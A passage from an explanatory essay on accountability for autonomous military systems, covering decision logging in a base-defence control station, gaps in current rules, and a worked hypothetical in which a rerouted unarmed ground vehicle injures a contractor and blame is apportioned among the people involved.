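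Blame does not always fall this way. Central Command cleared the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado, because they had followed their procedures. That was probably fair, but it makes it more important to find out who wrote the procedures and who knew about the software's problems.

### Records that an inquiry needs

An inquiry can look beyond the operator only if the system has recorded how each decision came about. Such a record is called provenance, and Navy researchers have worked on capturing it in IMPACT, the base-defence control station, while the system is running. A standard web model for provenance connects pieces of information, the activities that use or produce them, and the people or programs that carry out those activities.

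The record of an IMPACT play might show that the task manager turned a chat message about a boat into a task, another program recommended aircraft 3, the operator chose aircraft 5 instead, and the route planner drew the path. An investigator could trace the aircraft's movement back through each step. If sending aircraft 5 left the flight line uncovered, the record would show that a person chose it, though the software might still have failed to display the gap.

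A click doesn't prove that the operator made a judgement. The log should therefore also include what was on the screen and how long it had been there, since nobody can check a route and its reasons in half a second. Investigators would need several other things too:

- the version of the software and its settings
- the working agreement in force, with the names of those who approved it
- the sensor readings, including detections that the software discarded
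- the options it rejected, and why
- each warning, override and loss of contact

Devitt suggests that a vehicle's logbook could condense uneventful hours and highlight changes such as a lost sensor or an encounter with another object. This would help a busy supervisor, but investigators should also have the original data, because the summarizing program could misclassify the decisive moment as uneventful.

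Existing rules are fairly vague about such logs. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems but excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI call for auditable methods, data sources and documentation, but don't list the decisions a weapon must record. The GGE on LAWS draft would require states to have effective internal procedures for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the law of war. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported a later draft's requirement that the operation of autonomous weapons be traceable and explainable.

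The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the experts' chair describes measures in the report on responsibility and accountability. Austria complains in the same transcript that a few delegations forced late changes and that important paragraphs disappeared. Countries did not agree on a treaty in November, so each still largely decides what its forces record and who may see those records.

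### One rerouted vehicle

Suppose a working agreement at the base lets the controller reroute unarmed ground vehicles without approval, as long as two remain in reserve. One night an aircraft leaves the flight line, and the controller sends a vehicle along a service road to cover the gap. A contractor is crouching there to repair a cable. The vehicle is moving at 8 metres per second and recognises the contractor only 9 metres away. It needs half a second to react and then slows by 4 metres per second every second, so its stopping distance is

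8 × 0.5 + 8² ÷ (2 × 4) = 4 + 8 = 12 metres.

The vehicle hits the contractor at almost 5 metres per second and breaks their leg. If it had been travelling at 5 metres per second to begin with, it would have stopped in time, within about 5.6 metres.

The inquiry finds that five people could have prevented the accident, at least in principle:

| Person | What they knew | What they could have changed |
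|---|---|---|
| Commander | That morning's briefing mentioned repairs on the road | Close the road to vehicles that night |
| Operator | The new route had been on the screen for 40 seconds, but nobody had mentioned the repairs | Stop the vehicle, given a reason to |
| Developer | The sensor recognised crouching people late, as the release notes explained | Limit the vehicle's speed at night |
| Tester | All 200 night trials used standing dummies | Add crouching dummies, or report the omission |
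| Approving official | The notes described the weakness, so approval covered only roads closed to pedestrians | Make sure the commander received this condition |

Command responsibility does not apply here, because an accident with an unarmed patrol vehicle is not a war crime. Many accidents with unmanned teams will be of this kind. National law and the contract would probably govern the contractor's claim for compensation, which would not depend on finding one guilty person.

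Discipline should start with the official, who knew the danger and set a sensible condition but never checked that it had reached the base. The commander had less information about the sensor but knew that people would be working on the road, and left the standing permission unchanged. The developer disclosed the fault, which lessens the blame somewhat, though a lower speed at night would have been an easy precaution. Whether the tester deserves blame depends on who wrote the test plan and whether the report made its limits clear.

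The case against the operator is the weakest. Forty seconds was enough time to stop the vehicle, but the operator was supervising 11 other vehicles and had no reason to suspect this route. A log that recorded only the route, the time and the name of the person on duty would make the operator look responsible. If the log also included the approval, investigators would see that it lacked a condition and would turn to the official instead.

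The accident also fails the tracing condition, because the developer and the official understood the sensor's weakness and the commander knew about the repairs, but nobody knew about both. It also fails the tracking condition, because the controller responded to the gap in coverage and not to the need to keep workers safe.

If another vehicle hits a worker on the same road a week later, the commander can no longer claim not to have known about the sensor's weakness. Leaving the permission in place after the first accident would be a much more serious failure, and depending on national law, the commander could be prosecuted for negligence.
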